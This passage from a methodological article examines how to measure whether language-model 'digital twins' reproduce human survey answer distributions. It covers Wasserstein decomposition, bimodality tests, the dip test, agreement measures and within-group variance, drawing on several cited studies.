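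The split follows from two facts about averages. The average squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. The average gap is simply the difference between the two means. The variance of the gaps is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the paired answers. Rearranging gives:

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

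The three terms measure differences in location, spread and shape, in that order. The shape term is zero when one distribution is a shifted, stretched or shrunken copy of the other. Because ρ is calculated from values paired by rank, it doesn't show whether a digital twin matches its own person.

When A's answers are paired with H's, 40% of the pairs are two points apart, 52% are one point apart and 8% match. The squared distance is therefore 0.40 × 4 + 0.52 × 1 = 2.12.

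| | W₂² | Location | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 2.12 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Simulator B | 0.56 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Simulator C | 1.22 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Simulator A has no location error, and somewhat more than half of its squared distance comes from compressed spread. Giving A the same standard deviation as H would remove that part and leave only the shape term.

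However, a large shape term does not always mean that a peak has disappeared. C keeps both peaks, but its shape term is almost as large as A's because its camps are the wrong size, and shifting or stretching the answers cannot fix that.

A small shape term does not mean that the peaks have survived. The term is proportional to both standard deviations, so it vanishes as the simulated spread approaches zero. If a simulator answers 3 for everyone, its squared distance from H is 3.36, and all of it counts as spread even though the two peaks have become one.

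### The split in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues applied the split to the four datasets in which they had measured SD ratios and effective answers. The first column below is W₁ divided by the length of the scale, and the others are shares of W₂²:

| Dataset | Median W₁ / scale length | Location | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 0.131 | 16.9% | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.154 | 36.6% | 25.5% | 31.9% |
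| SocSci210 | 0.186 | 22.3% | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| ANES | 0.089 | 40.0% | 3.9% | 59.5% |

Each share is a median across items, calculated separately, so the rows do not add up to 100%. Like the median SD ratio, the shares leave out SocSci210's 28 zero-variance outcomes.

In the Megastudy, location is the smallest of the three parts, so correcting every simulated average to match the human one would still leave most of the squared distance on a typical item. In Twin-2K-500, location is the largest part, so the same correction would remove a larger share. W₁ alone would not show this difference, because it is similar in the two datasets.

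The ANES row shows why shares should be read alongside totals. GPT-3's answers had nearly the human spread, so the spread term is small and location and shape take larger shares. But the total distance is the smallest of the four, and with so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the shape share runs from 32% to 89%.

The shape term was statistically significant on at least 96% of the items in every dataset. This is weaker evidence of distortion than it sounds, because coarse scales create a shape term by themselves. Suppose people are spread evenly over answers 1 to 5, and a simulator halves every answer's distance from the middle. The simulated answers are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. If they are rounded to whole numbers, with half of the 2.5s and 3.5s rounded up and half rounded down, the proportions giving answers 1 to 5 are 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The squared distance from the human answers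 is 0.60, of which the shape term is 0.19, or 32%. The shape term's share is about the same in three of the four datasets, but in this example it comes only from shrinkage and rounding.

Ahn and colleagues' skewness test is more convincing because it allows for rounding, and it found distorted shapes in Twin-2K-500 and SocSci210 as well as in the Megastudy. In SocSci210, the skewness of the simulated answers was almost uncorrelated with that of the human answers (−0.03, compared with 0.63 for the rescaled human answers).

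### Nine experiments on business decisions

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis. Their simulated managers reproduced many experimental effects but missed the distributions behind them. The human data came from a project in which several research teams repeated well-known experiments at different sites. The study gave 11 models the original instructions and generated as many simulated observations as there were human ones. The prompts cast the model as a manager or similar figure and asked it to maximise profit, but included no persona. Responses could therefore vary only because of randomness in the model's output and earlier events in the game.

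All 11 models were well short of the human distributions by Wasserstein distance. For LLaMA-70B, one of the stronger models, Zhang and colleagues then compared the distance with two simpler quantities:

- mean mismatch = |simulated mean − human mean|
- dispersion mismatch = |simulated SD − human SD|

Dispersion accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments, on supply-chain orders, minimum prices in auctions, demand forecasts and how much stock to buy. LLaMA-70B still reproduced the original finding in the last three of these. The mean was the larger problem in two experiments, one on bidding and one on whether customers infer quality from a queue. The other three experiments were mixed.

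These percentages are rougher than the shares in Ahn and colleagues' split because the two mismatches do not generally add up to the distance. For Simulator C, they would be 100% and 17% of W₁. There is also no separate term for a change in shape, such as a lost peak. The percentages are best used to judge which mismatch is larger.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the simulations by adding "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompt. This mostly moved the mean and had little effect on the spread. The distance fell in some experiments and rose in others, depending on whether the mean moved toward the human mean.

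In one inventory experiment, reasoning brought LLaMA-70B's orders closer to the human level. The average order rose from 9.20 to 9.96 when the manager paid for stock up front, and from 7.93 to 9.51 when customers' payments financed it. But the difference between the two conditions, which the experiment was designed to detect, shrank from 1.26 to 0.45. The study calculates Wasserstein distance separately for each condition, so the distance can fall in both while the estimate of the effect gets worse.

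The simulated managers' written reasoning may help explain the missing spread. Zhang and colleagues had another model score it for several habits, including justifying the same decision round after round. Simulated managers that did this more often tended to be further from people, especially in dispersion. People in the same position often react to the latest good or bad result, even when they would earn more by holding steady.

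Raising the temperature widened the spread. Searching over temperature and related settings cut Qwen-32B's distance by between 12% and 76%, depending on the experiment. The search used the human answers to find the best settings, which differed between experiments, so a researcher without human data could not count on such gains. High temperatures also produced many unusable replies.

### A model that chose 5 for a religious group

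Czolgowski and Iyasele give an example of a distance that combines a wrong average with missing variety. They used a World Values Survey question that asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. Three models answered it for 63 groups defined by sex, age and education in China, Slovakia and the United States, with 100 answers per group.

Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rest were spread widely over the scale. Bielik, a Polish model, gave 5 about 90% of the time. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers was about 3.3 points, or 0.365 after dividing by the scale's length of 9. The average for all Americans in the survey was 6.7. If this group's average was similar, the model's average was about 1.7 points too low, which would explain roughly half of the distance. The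 other half would then come from disagreement among the men that the model didn't reproduce.

The researchers also argue that some groups are easier to match than others. A simulator that always gives the same answer gets closest by choosing the group's median, and the remaining distance is then the average distance of people's answers from that median. This is 1.76 points for H but only 0.3 for a public with the distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). A simulator with no variety can therefore look accurate for a group that largely agrees and poor for one that does not, even if it has no more information about the first group.

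Czolgowski and Iyasele use this argument to explain why Bielik and Google's Gemma both had their smallest distances for China, where 52% of people chose 1. The explanation fits Bielik, which gave mostly low answers for Chinese groups, but not Gemma as they describe it. They say Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group, while the Chinese average was 2.8. W₁ cannot be smaller than the difference between the means, so Gemma's distance for China should be at least 4.2/9 = 0.47, but they report 0.199. Either the description or the figure must be wrong.

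### Unequal steps and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

Numbering the options 1, 2, 3 and so on assumes that neighbouring answers are equally far apart. People may feel that the step from "strongly oppose" to "oppose" is larger than the step from "oppose" to "neutral". Suppose the outer steps are 1.25 points wide and the inner ones 0.75, which keeps the scale the same length. Multiplying each gap by the width of its step gives 0.62 for Simulator B and 0.60 for C, so C now has the smaller distance, and B's narrow lead depended on the untested assumption of equal spacing.

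Some questions have answers with no natural order. For this reason, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) used only questions with ordered scales in *ChronoCulture* and removed answers such as "don't know". *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that OpinionQA treats all its questions as ordered. The same paper reports the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance and the average of the two. With W₁ divided by the scale length and the square root of JSD in bits, the average would be 0.53 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C. This average ranks C clearly first, but mainly because B and C differ more in the Jensen-Shannon part, so equal weights do not give the two parts equal influence.

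The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance uses the order of the answers without assuming anything about the size of the steps. It is the largest single gap between the cumulative distributions:

KS = max |F(k) − G(k)|

The table of gaps gives 0.38 for Simulator A, 0.20 for B and 0.15 for C, so C ranks first. At any cut-off on the scale, C's simulated share is within 15 percentage points of the human share. This is useful to someone who has to base a decision on a threshold but does not yet know where it will be.

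KS keeps only the largest gap, so it doesn't measure how far people have moved. A simulator that reproduced H but moved 15% of the public from strong to mild opposition would have a KS distance of 0.15. C has the same KS distance, although that 15% ends up in strong support. W₁ is 0.15 for the simulator and 0.60 for C.

Some papers report KS similarity, which is 1 minus the KS distance. In their literature review, Ahn and colleagues note that Maier and colleagues (2025) obtained similarities of 0.26 to 0.46 when a model gave ratings directly, and up to 0.92 when they converted its written answers into ratings based on their meaning.

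### Dividing by the length of the scale

Dividing W₁ by the length of the scale lets us combine questions with different numbers of options, but it also changes what counts as a large error. If everyone moves one step, the distance is 1 on a yes-or-no question, 0.25 on a five-point scale and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. On a yes-or-no question, W₁ is the difference between the real and simulated percentages answering yes, so it measures only the difference in means. An average over a questionnaire with different scales therefore partly reflects its mix of scales.

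Real changes in opinion help put these numbers in context. Saha and colleagues collected 10,360 cases in which people in the same country were asked the same survey question in two different years, often decades apart. The distance between the two years, divided by the scale length, was below 0.10 in 79% of cases and 0.20 or more in only 4%. One large change was in Bangladesh, where the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. The published percentages give a distance of about 0.25, although "very bad" remained the most common answer.

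By this standard, the distances between simulated and human answers are considerable. The Megastudy's median of 0.131 is larger than the change in national opinion in at least 79% of those cases. The same result expressed as an OpinionQA alignment score is 0.87, which sounds much more reassuring.

### Averages over questions, groups and years

An average distance can stay nearly constant while the errors move from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave Bielik further training on the five American groups for which it had done worst, using questions unrelated to religion. The distance fell for all five, by 17% on average. For the other 58 groups, it rose by an average of 0.019, which was not statistically significant. But it rose by 50% on average for Chinese groups and fell by 10% for Slovak groups. The training had moved answers up the scale for every group, which brought them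 closer to the real answers where people were religious but further away where they were not.

The training examples contained only the most common human answer to each question, so they could teach the model where a group's answers are located but gave no direct information about how much its members disagree. The improvement for the American groups therefore probably came more from a better match in location than from restored variety. Splitting W₂² before and after training could have tested this.

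Saha and colleagues asked six models to predict the distribution of answers in each of two years. Averaging the errors does not show whether a model was right about both years of the same case. In 80% to 87% of the cases where opinion had shifted noticeably, both predictions were closest to the real answers from a single year. A model that gives nearly the same prediction for both years can have a modest average error and still miss the change.

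Averages over questions also omit how answers to different questions are related. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of personas with about a million human personality questionnaires and reported both an averaged Wasserstein distance and a "sliced" one. The sliced version combines the answers in many ways, compares the simulated and human distributions of each combination, and averages the results. When Qwen2.5-72B answered the questions, personas written by Qwen were closer to the human responses than those written by Llama on the averaged distance (0.264 against 0.276), but further from them on the sliced one (0.279 against 0.268).

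## Lost bimodality: when two camps become one middle group

A simulator can match the average and the spread of human answers exactly and still turn two opposed camps into one middle group. Simulator A loses both the camps and most of the spread, so it can't show the two faults separately. A second invented example can:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-camp public | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
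| One-peak simulator | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Most of the public is mildly for or against the proposal, and few people are neutral. Neutral is the most common answer in the simulator. Both distributions have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.2. The variances match because 80% of the public is one point from the mean and 10% is two points away (0.8×1 + 0.1×4 = 1.2), while 40% of the simulated answers are one point away and 20% are two points away (0.4×1 + 0.2×4 = 1.2).

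The mean error is therefore 0 and the SD ratio is 1. Entropy makes the simulator look more varied than the public, with 4.4 effective answers compared with the public's 3.5.

JSD (0.13) and W₁ (0.40) do detect a difference. The squared second-order distance is also 0.40, and because the means and standard deviations match, all of it comes from the difference in shape. But none of these values shows that the two camps have merged. Suppose another simulator moved half of each camp to the nearer end of the scale, giving (0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25). W₁ would again be 0.40 and JSD would be slightly higher, at 0.15, even though this simulator keeps both camps and makes them more extreme.

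A W₁ of 0.40 would not look alarming either. Divided by the length of the scale, it is 0.10, which is better than the Megastudy's median of 0.131.

### The bimodality coefficient

The best-known direct measure of two peaks combines skewness with kurtosis. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean divided by σ³, and kurtosis is the average fourth power of that difference divided by σ⁴. Kurtosis is high when a few answers are far from the mean and the rest are close to it, and low when most answers are about equally far from the mean, as in two balanced camps.

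bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Both invented distributions are symmetrical, so their skewness is 0. The public's kurtosis is (0.8×1 + 0.1×16)/1.2² = 1.67, which gives a coefficient of 0.60. The simulator's is (0.4×1 + 0.2×16)/1.2² = 2.5, which gives 0.40.

Researchers usually take a bimodality coefficient above 5/9 (about 0.556) as a sign of two peaks, because a continuous uniform distribution scores 5/9. But a uniform distribution on a short scale scores higher, at 0.57 with seven options, 0.59 with five and 0.61 with four. The usual threshold would therefore classify Simulator B as bimodal, even though all its answers are equally common. The two-camp public scores only slightly higher than a uniform distribution on the same scale.

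Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, trace the formula to a software manual, where it appeared under "Miscellaneous Formulas", and warn that lopsided distributions can produce misleading scores. The distribution (0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02) has a single peak at one end but scores 0.79, well above the two-camp public's score. In one of their examples, adding a clear second peak to a lopsided distribution lowers the coefficient because the distribution becomes less lopsided.

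A different weakness matters more for flattened simulations. If respondents use only two answers, the coefficient is always 1, its maximum, even if the answers are next to each other on the scale and 95% of respondents choose the same one. On Pew Research Center's question about whether President Trump "stands up for what he believes in", people used all four answers and scored 0.69, while their digital twins used only the two favourable ones and scored 1. The twins therefore appear more divided than the public by this measure. If every respondent gives the same answer, the coefficient is undefined.

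The coefficient also has no known sampling distribution, so it cannot provide a proper significance test. Pfister and colleagues point out that their version of the formula uses excess kurtosis, which is ordinary kurtosis minus 3, while MATLAB's standard kurtosis function returns ordinary kurtosis. In a large sample, a researcher who forgot to subtract 3 would get a coefficient of about 0.21 for the two-camp public instead of 0.60.

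### The dip test on a five-point scale

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, offer a formal test of whether a distribution has more than one peak. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative distribution gets steeper up to the peak and less steep after it. The dip is the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest curve of that form. The test compares this gap with the gaps that arise by chance in samples from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked shape easiest to mistake for two peaks.

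In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) compared the dip test with the bimodality coefficient and a third method, and generally preferred the dip test. Pfister and colleagues suggest using both the dip test and the coefficient, and diagnosing two peaks with confidence only when they agree.

Hartigan and Hartigan's reference distribution is continuous, which is a problem on scales with few answer options. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, but the cumulative curve of five-point answers jumps at every answer. If 20% of responses fall on one answer, a curve with no jump there must be off by at least 0.10. The one-peak simulator therefore has a dip of 0.10, and so does a uniform distribution, although neither has two peaks.

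Mächler explains in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that dips that arise by chance shrink with the square root of the sample size. With a few hundred respondents, these dips are well below 0.10, so the test would wrongly reject a single peak.

A simple remedy is to add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each answer, which spreads the answers evenly around each point of the scale. The dip then falls to 0 for the one-peak simulator and stays at 0.075 for the two-camp public. Since the added numbers are random, the researcher should repeat the calculation several times.

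### Van der Eijk's agreement measure

In 2001, the political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a measure designed for short ordered scales. It runs from 1, when everyone gives the same answer, through 0, when all answers are equally common, to −1, when half the respondents choose each end of the scale.

The calculation cuts a distribution into layers, each with equal shares of the answers it contains. The two-camp public has three:

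- 5% of the public at each of the five answers (25% in all)
- a further 5% at each of 2, 3 and 4 (15%)
- the remaining 30% at 2 and 30% at 4 (60%)

For an item with K options and a layer that uses S of them:

- layer score = U × [1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)]
- U = [(K − 2)·T − (K − 1)·D] / [(K − 2)·(T + D)]

T and D count sets of three options in which two are used and one is not. A set counts towards T if the unused option lies outside the other two, and towards D if it lies between them. If a layer has only one answer, U is 1.

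In the last layer of the example, options 1 and 5 lie outside the used pair and option 3 lies between them, so T = 2, D = 1 and U = 2/9. The layer's score is 2/9 × 3/4 = 0.17. The other two layers score 0 and 0.5. Weighting each layer by its share of people gives an overall score of 0.15×0.5 + 0.60×0.17 = 0.18. The one-peak simulator scores 0.35.

| | Bimodality coefficient | Dip after adding random numbers | Agreement |
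|---|---|---|---|
| Two-camp public | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.18 |
| One-peak simulator | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| H (humans) | 0.87 | 0.125 | −0.66 |
| Simulator A | 0.27 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Simulator B | 0.59 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Simulator C | 0.88 | 0.069 | −0.06 |

The dips in the table are calculated from complete distributions, so they have no sampling error. Only the three distributions with two peaks have dips above 0.

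The agreement score measures polarisation, not the number of peaks. It is slightly positive for the two-camp public, whose camps are close together. Simulators B and C have almost the same score, because C's surplus of strong supporters counts as agreement and cancels out most of the effect of the division.

With so few options, another useful check is to look for a valley, an answer that is less common than some answer on each side of it. In the two-camp public, the neutral share is 30 percentage points below either peak. But a valley of two or three points in a small sample could easily be chance.

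### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Researchers seem to use these tests rarely on simulated respondents. Of the papers Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 11 checked distributions. The measures listed for those papers include standard deviations, chi-square tests, JSD and Wasserstein distances, but no test for the number of peaks. Ahn and colleagues chart how often the simulated answers in their own four datasets lost a second peak, but their main tests of shape are the Wasserstein split and the skewness comparison.

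The table gives the results of the skewness comparison, in which the shrunken human answers have the same mean and spread as the model's. The last column adds the correlation for kurtosis:

| Dataset | Skewness: shrunken human answers | Skewness: model's answers | Kurtosis: model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| SocSci210 | 0.63 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

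Each figure is a correlation, across items, with the original human answers. The gap in the Megastudy widens to 0.87 versus 0.25 when Ahn and colleagues correlate ranks instead, so a few extreme items do not explain it.

The models' distributions clearly have the wrong shape, but this doesn't necessarily mean that two camps have merged into one. The two-camp public and the one-peak simulator both have a skewness of 0, so comparing skewness would miss the merger. Their kurtosis does differ, and the models reproduce kurtosis poorly. However, Ahn and colleagues do not report how much shrinking and rounding distort kurtosis, so some of the mismatch may come from compressed spread alone.

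Answers to a survey question about abortion show two camps. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) uses the 2020 wave of ANES, in which 10% of people said the law should never permit abortion and 23% would permit it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Another 14% would permit it for other reasons once the need is clear, and 50% would always leave it to the woman. Most of the rest chose "other". The third position is less common than the positions on either side of it, so the distribution has two peaks, at 23% and 50%. Without "other", the bimodality coefficient is 0.73, above the 0.61 of a uniform distribution over four options. A question about unauthorised immigrants has one peak, at 55%, and a coefficient of 0.50.

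Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 personas with up to four facts about sex, race, education and religion, and recorded the probability of each answer. When the personas left out religion, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that abortion should always be the woman's choice. When religion was included, it was that the law should permit abortion only in extreme cases. Both answers are peaks in the human responses, and the compromise between them was not the models' most common answer in either case.

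Li and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this jump. A model rewarded for matching an unknown person's opinion does best by always giving the most common answer. In the two-camp public, always answering 2 matches 40% of people, while always answering 3 matches only 10%, so this incentive erases a camp. If the model is instead rewarded for being close, the neutral answer, 3, is better, with an average error of 1 point against 1.1, and the result is a false middle group. Whether either incentive drives these models is uncertain, since Li and colleagues infer it from the answers and did not vary the training.

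A comparison of 395 subgroups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree, found less variety in GPT-4's answers than in people's. On abortion, at least 95% of members gave the same answer in about 40% of the human subgroups, compared with 80% for GPT-4. On immigration, the figures were 30% and nearly 100%. The true gap is probably larger, because the survey averages only 16 people per subgroup and a subgroup of one is always unanimous.

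These figures come from the variation ratio, the share of respondents who do not give the most common answer. It can show that nearly everyone agrees, but not that two camps have merged. The most common answer has a 40% share in both the two-camp public and the one-peak simulator, so both have a variation ratio of 0.60.

### More than two kinds of people

Human answers can also mix several groups that do not form separate peaks. For example, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game in *The 11-20 Money Request Game* to measure how many steps ahead people think. Each player requests an amount between 11 and 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, the next step is 18, and so on. Almost all of their players went no further than three steps, to 17.

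Because these groups choose neighbouring numbers, their answers can blend into one peak. The same happens on continuous scales, where two equally large groups with normally distributed answers and the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight models from 2023 and 2024 play the game 1,000 times each and compared them with the 108 original players. GPT-4 chose 19 every time. Its JSD from the human distribution was 0.50, apparently in nats, which is 0.72 bits. (Claude 3 Sonnet moved from nearly always 20 to nearly always 19 between two rounds of testing. The reported JSD between the rounds is 0.60, but in bits it would be about 0.86.)

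GPT-3.5's choices, by contrast, varied more than people's and clustered around 12, around 15 and 16, and at 19, but its JSD was still 0.42 nats. Its most frequent choices did not include 17, the typical human choice. When Gao and colleagues had it explain its choices, the explanations often got the rules wrong, for instance by treating 35 as the most a player could earn. Several peaks are therefore no evidence of several kinds of players, and a researcher also needs to check where the peaks are and how large.

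Gao and colleagues recruited another 143 Americans and gave the models their demographic details, but this did not make the models' choices more varied. Only one attempt produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one, with a JSD of 0.015. It used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same 108 human answers it was compared with. Its answers were also unstable. When the test was repeated, they differed from its first set by a JSD of 0.06, four times the difference between the first set and the human data.

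### Two peaks without two camps

Two peaks may come from how people use a scale rather than from disagreement. Suppose real opinion looks like the one-peak simulator, but three quarters of the people with neutral views dislike the middle option and pick 2 or 4 at random. The distribution of answers becomes (0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10), which closely resembles the two-camp public. On a scale from 0 to 100, a preference for round numbers can create many more peaks that do not correspond to camps.

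How much this matters depends on what the simulator is used for. A company that wants to predict survey results needs it to reproduce the peaks whatever their cause, so the one-peak simulator is still wrong. A political scientist who wants to know whether the country is divided might get a more accurate answer from that simulator than from the survey.

Repeated answers rule out a general habit of agreeing, one version of the objection, as a general explanation. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues attribute only 6.4% of the variance in people's departures from the item means to a stable tendency to answer high or low on everything, and 54.8% to stable differences specific to the question. These figures don't rule out a habit of avoiding the middle, which pushes some answers up and others down and so would count mostly among the question-specific differences.

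The objection applies less to the abortion question because each option describes a policy rather than a degree of agreement. Someone who avoids the middle of rating scales has no obvious reason to avoid the third policy. But that policy requires the need for an abortion to be "clearly established", and a looser compromise might have attracted more people and made the dip between the two camps shallower.

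A stronger check is whether people at the two peaks also differ on something other than a rating scale, such as how they vote. If they do, a dislike of the middle option probably does not fully explain the two peaks, because people who picked a side at random would vote much like those on the other side.

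## Flattening within groups and across questions that pooled measures miss

Most of the measures above pool everyone's answers to a single question, so they don't capture who gave which answer or what the same person said about other subjects. A simulator can reproduce both peaks in a divided public's answers and still put the wrong people at each one. It can also make the members of a group far too alike, or each person's opinions far too consistent with one another, without affecting the score.

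### The law of total variance

The variance of a whole sample has two parts, one from differences inside groups and one from differences between the groups' averages:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

In symbols, for groups with shares w, means μ_g and variances σ_g²:

σ² = Σ w·σ_g² + Σ w·(μ_g − μ)²

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. It allows too little variation within groups to hide behind too much variation between them. Suppose two parties of equal size rate a law from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support):

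| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first party | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 1.44 |
| People, second party | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 1.44 |
| Simulated, first party | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Simulated, second party | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.16 |

Both human party means are 0.4 points from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between the parties is 0.4² = 0.16. Adding the variance of 1.44 within the parties gives a total of 1.60. Both simulated party means are 1.2 points from 3, so the variance between the parties is 1.2² = 1.44, and adding the 0.16 within the parties gives the same total.

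Pooling the two parties gives (0.10, 0.40, 0, 0.40, 0.10) for both people and simulated respondents. The simulator therefore scores perfectly on every pooled measure, with an SD ratio of 1, a JSD and Wasserstein distance of 0, and both peaks in the right place. Yet 35% of people in the first party support the law, and none of their simulated counterparts do.

The SD ratio within the parties reveals the problem, because it is only 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. So does eta-squared (η²), the share of the total variance that group membership explains:

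η² = variance of the group means / total variance

The share of total variance that lies between groups is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. In the example, it rises from 0.16/1.60 = 0.10 among people to 1.44/1.60 = 0.90 in the simulation. Calculating the earlier measures separately for each party also reveals the flattening, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 and a JSD of 0.20 in both parties.

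Eta-squared can be too high because the simulated party means are too far apart or because answers vary too little within each party. If the means were wrong but the spread within each party were right, eta-squared would be 1.44/2.88 = 0.50. If the means were right but the variance within each party were 0.16 (which would require answers between whole numbers), it would also be 0.16/0.32 = 0.50. To distinguish these cases, researchers also need to report the SD ratio within groups.

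### When a persona predicts too much

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared eta-squared for people and language models on questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They gave demographic personas to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama. Each model answered once with a single option and once with a probability for every option.

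Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Among people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On gender roles, political views explain about 10% of the variance among people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. Pew Research Center's twins also exaggerated party differences on the question about billionaires.

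The pooled scores did not reveal the flattening within groups. When Chen and colleagues asked Sonnet for probabilities instead of a single answer, its average JSD on the American questions fell from 0.082 to 0.017, which looks like a large improvement. But the median excess in eta-squared (the simulated value minus the human one) rose from 0.081 to 0.104.

Such errors could mislead a firm that uses simulated customers to decide which group to target. With single answers, Sonnet picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. It also produced differences that barely exist among real people, such as a 74-percentage-point gap between education groups on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The real gap was less than 5 points.

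Eta-squared treats answers as numbers, so for questions whose answers have no natural order, Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V, which measures the association between group and answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet's median excess on the American survey was 0.15 with single answers. The evidence was less uniform than for eta-squared, because the excess was statistically clear for only 22 of 40 combinations of question and group.

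Simulated responses can exaggerate the differences between groups and still have too little variety within each group, as the two-party example shows. Chen and colleagues take flattening to mean the loss of differences between groups, and they present their result as its opposite.

Wang and colleagues measured variety within groups directly. They asked people from 16 identity groups open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and had each model answer 100 times per question from the perspective of each group. They compared how much the answers varied in wording and meaning, and how many different ratings appeared when each answer was converted to a five-point scale. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five ratings.

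Models answering as non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone had the same experience. One human participant said they used both "he" and "they", and another described disputes over who counts as non-binary.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because a hundred real women differ in age, income, politics and much else, while the model received the same one-line description every time. The ratings were also not fully comparable, because people rated their own texts and GPT-3.5 rated the models' texts. But this difference in raters cannot explain the lack of variety in the texts themselves.

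Nonsense can also score high on a measure of variety. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its wording became as varied as people's, but only because the model had started to produce gibberish. The measures of variety in meaning stayed below the human level.

### Personas with 31 facts

More detailed personas do not solve the problem. Suchecki and Florès used regression to split the variance of answers in their European data into a part that the 31 persona facts explain and a part that they do not. This is the law of total variance applied to very narrow groups. The figures are averages over 15 questions, with the total human variance set to 1:

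| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance corresponds to an SD ratio of about 0.93, which would pass most checks for compressed spread, but the ratio for the unexplained part alone is about 0.56. GPT-5-mini's ratios are about 0.78 for the total and 0.43 for the unexplained part.

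The excess is greatest when a fact in the persona closely resembles the question. For example, one question was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. The persona explained 0.23 of the variance in people's answers, but in both models it produced 1.22 times the total human variance. In GPT-5-mini, two thirds of the explained variance came from a single fact, how much the person valued following rules, though real people who value rules evidently disagree about how to bring up children.

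A persona can explain less variation in a model's answers than in people's, but a larger share of the total. On interest in politics, the persona produced less variation in Gemini's answers (0.10) than in people's (0.21), because nearly 80% of Gemini's answers were "Quite interested". But it explained 44% of the total variation in Gemini's answers, compared with 21% among people.

Random error in survey answers, such as a misread question or a passing mood, is unlikely to fully explain why people look less predictable than GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, to close the gap on a typical question, more than three quarters of the variance in human answers would have to be noise. But most of the individual variation in the Twin-2K-500 answers was stable over time.

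Asking the model again does not restore the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The answers varied between runs, but this variation equaled only 12% of the human variance that the persona leaves unexplained.

### Comparing accuracy between groups

A pooled score can also be good when a simulation works well for large groups but badly for small ones. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues test for this with the Fidelity Parity Ratio in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They use the Wasserstein distance to measure how faithful simulated answers are for each group, then compare the groups. A ratio of 1 means equal fidelity. They treat a ratio below four fifths as a warning, the same threshold American regulators use to screen for discrimination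 in hiring.

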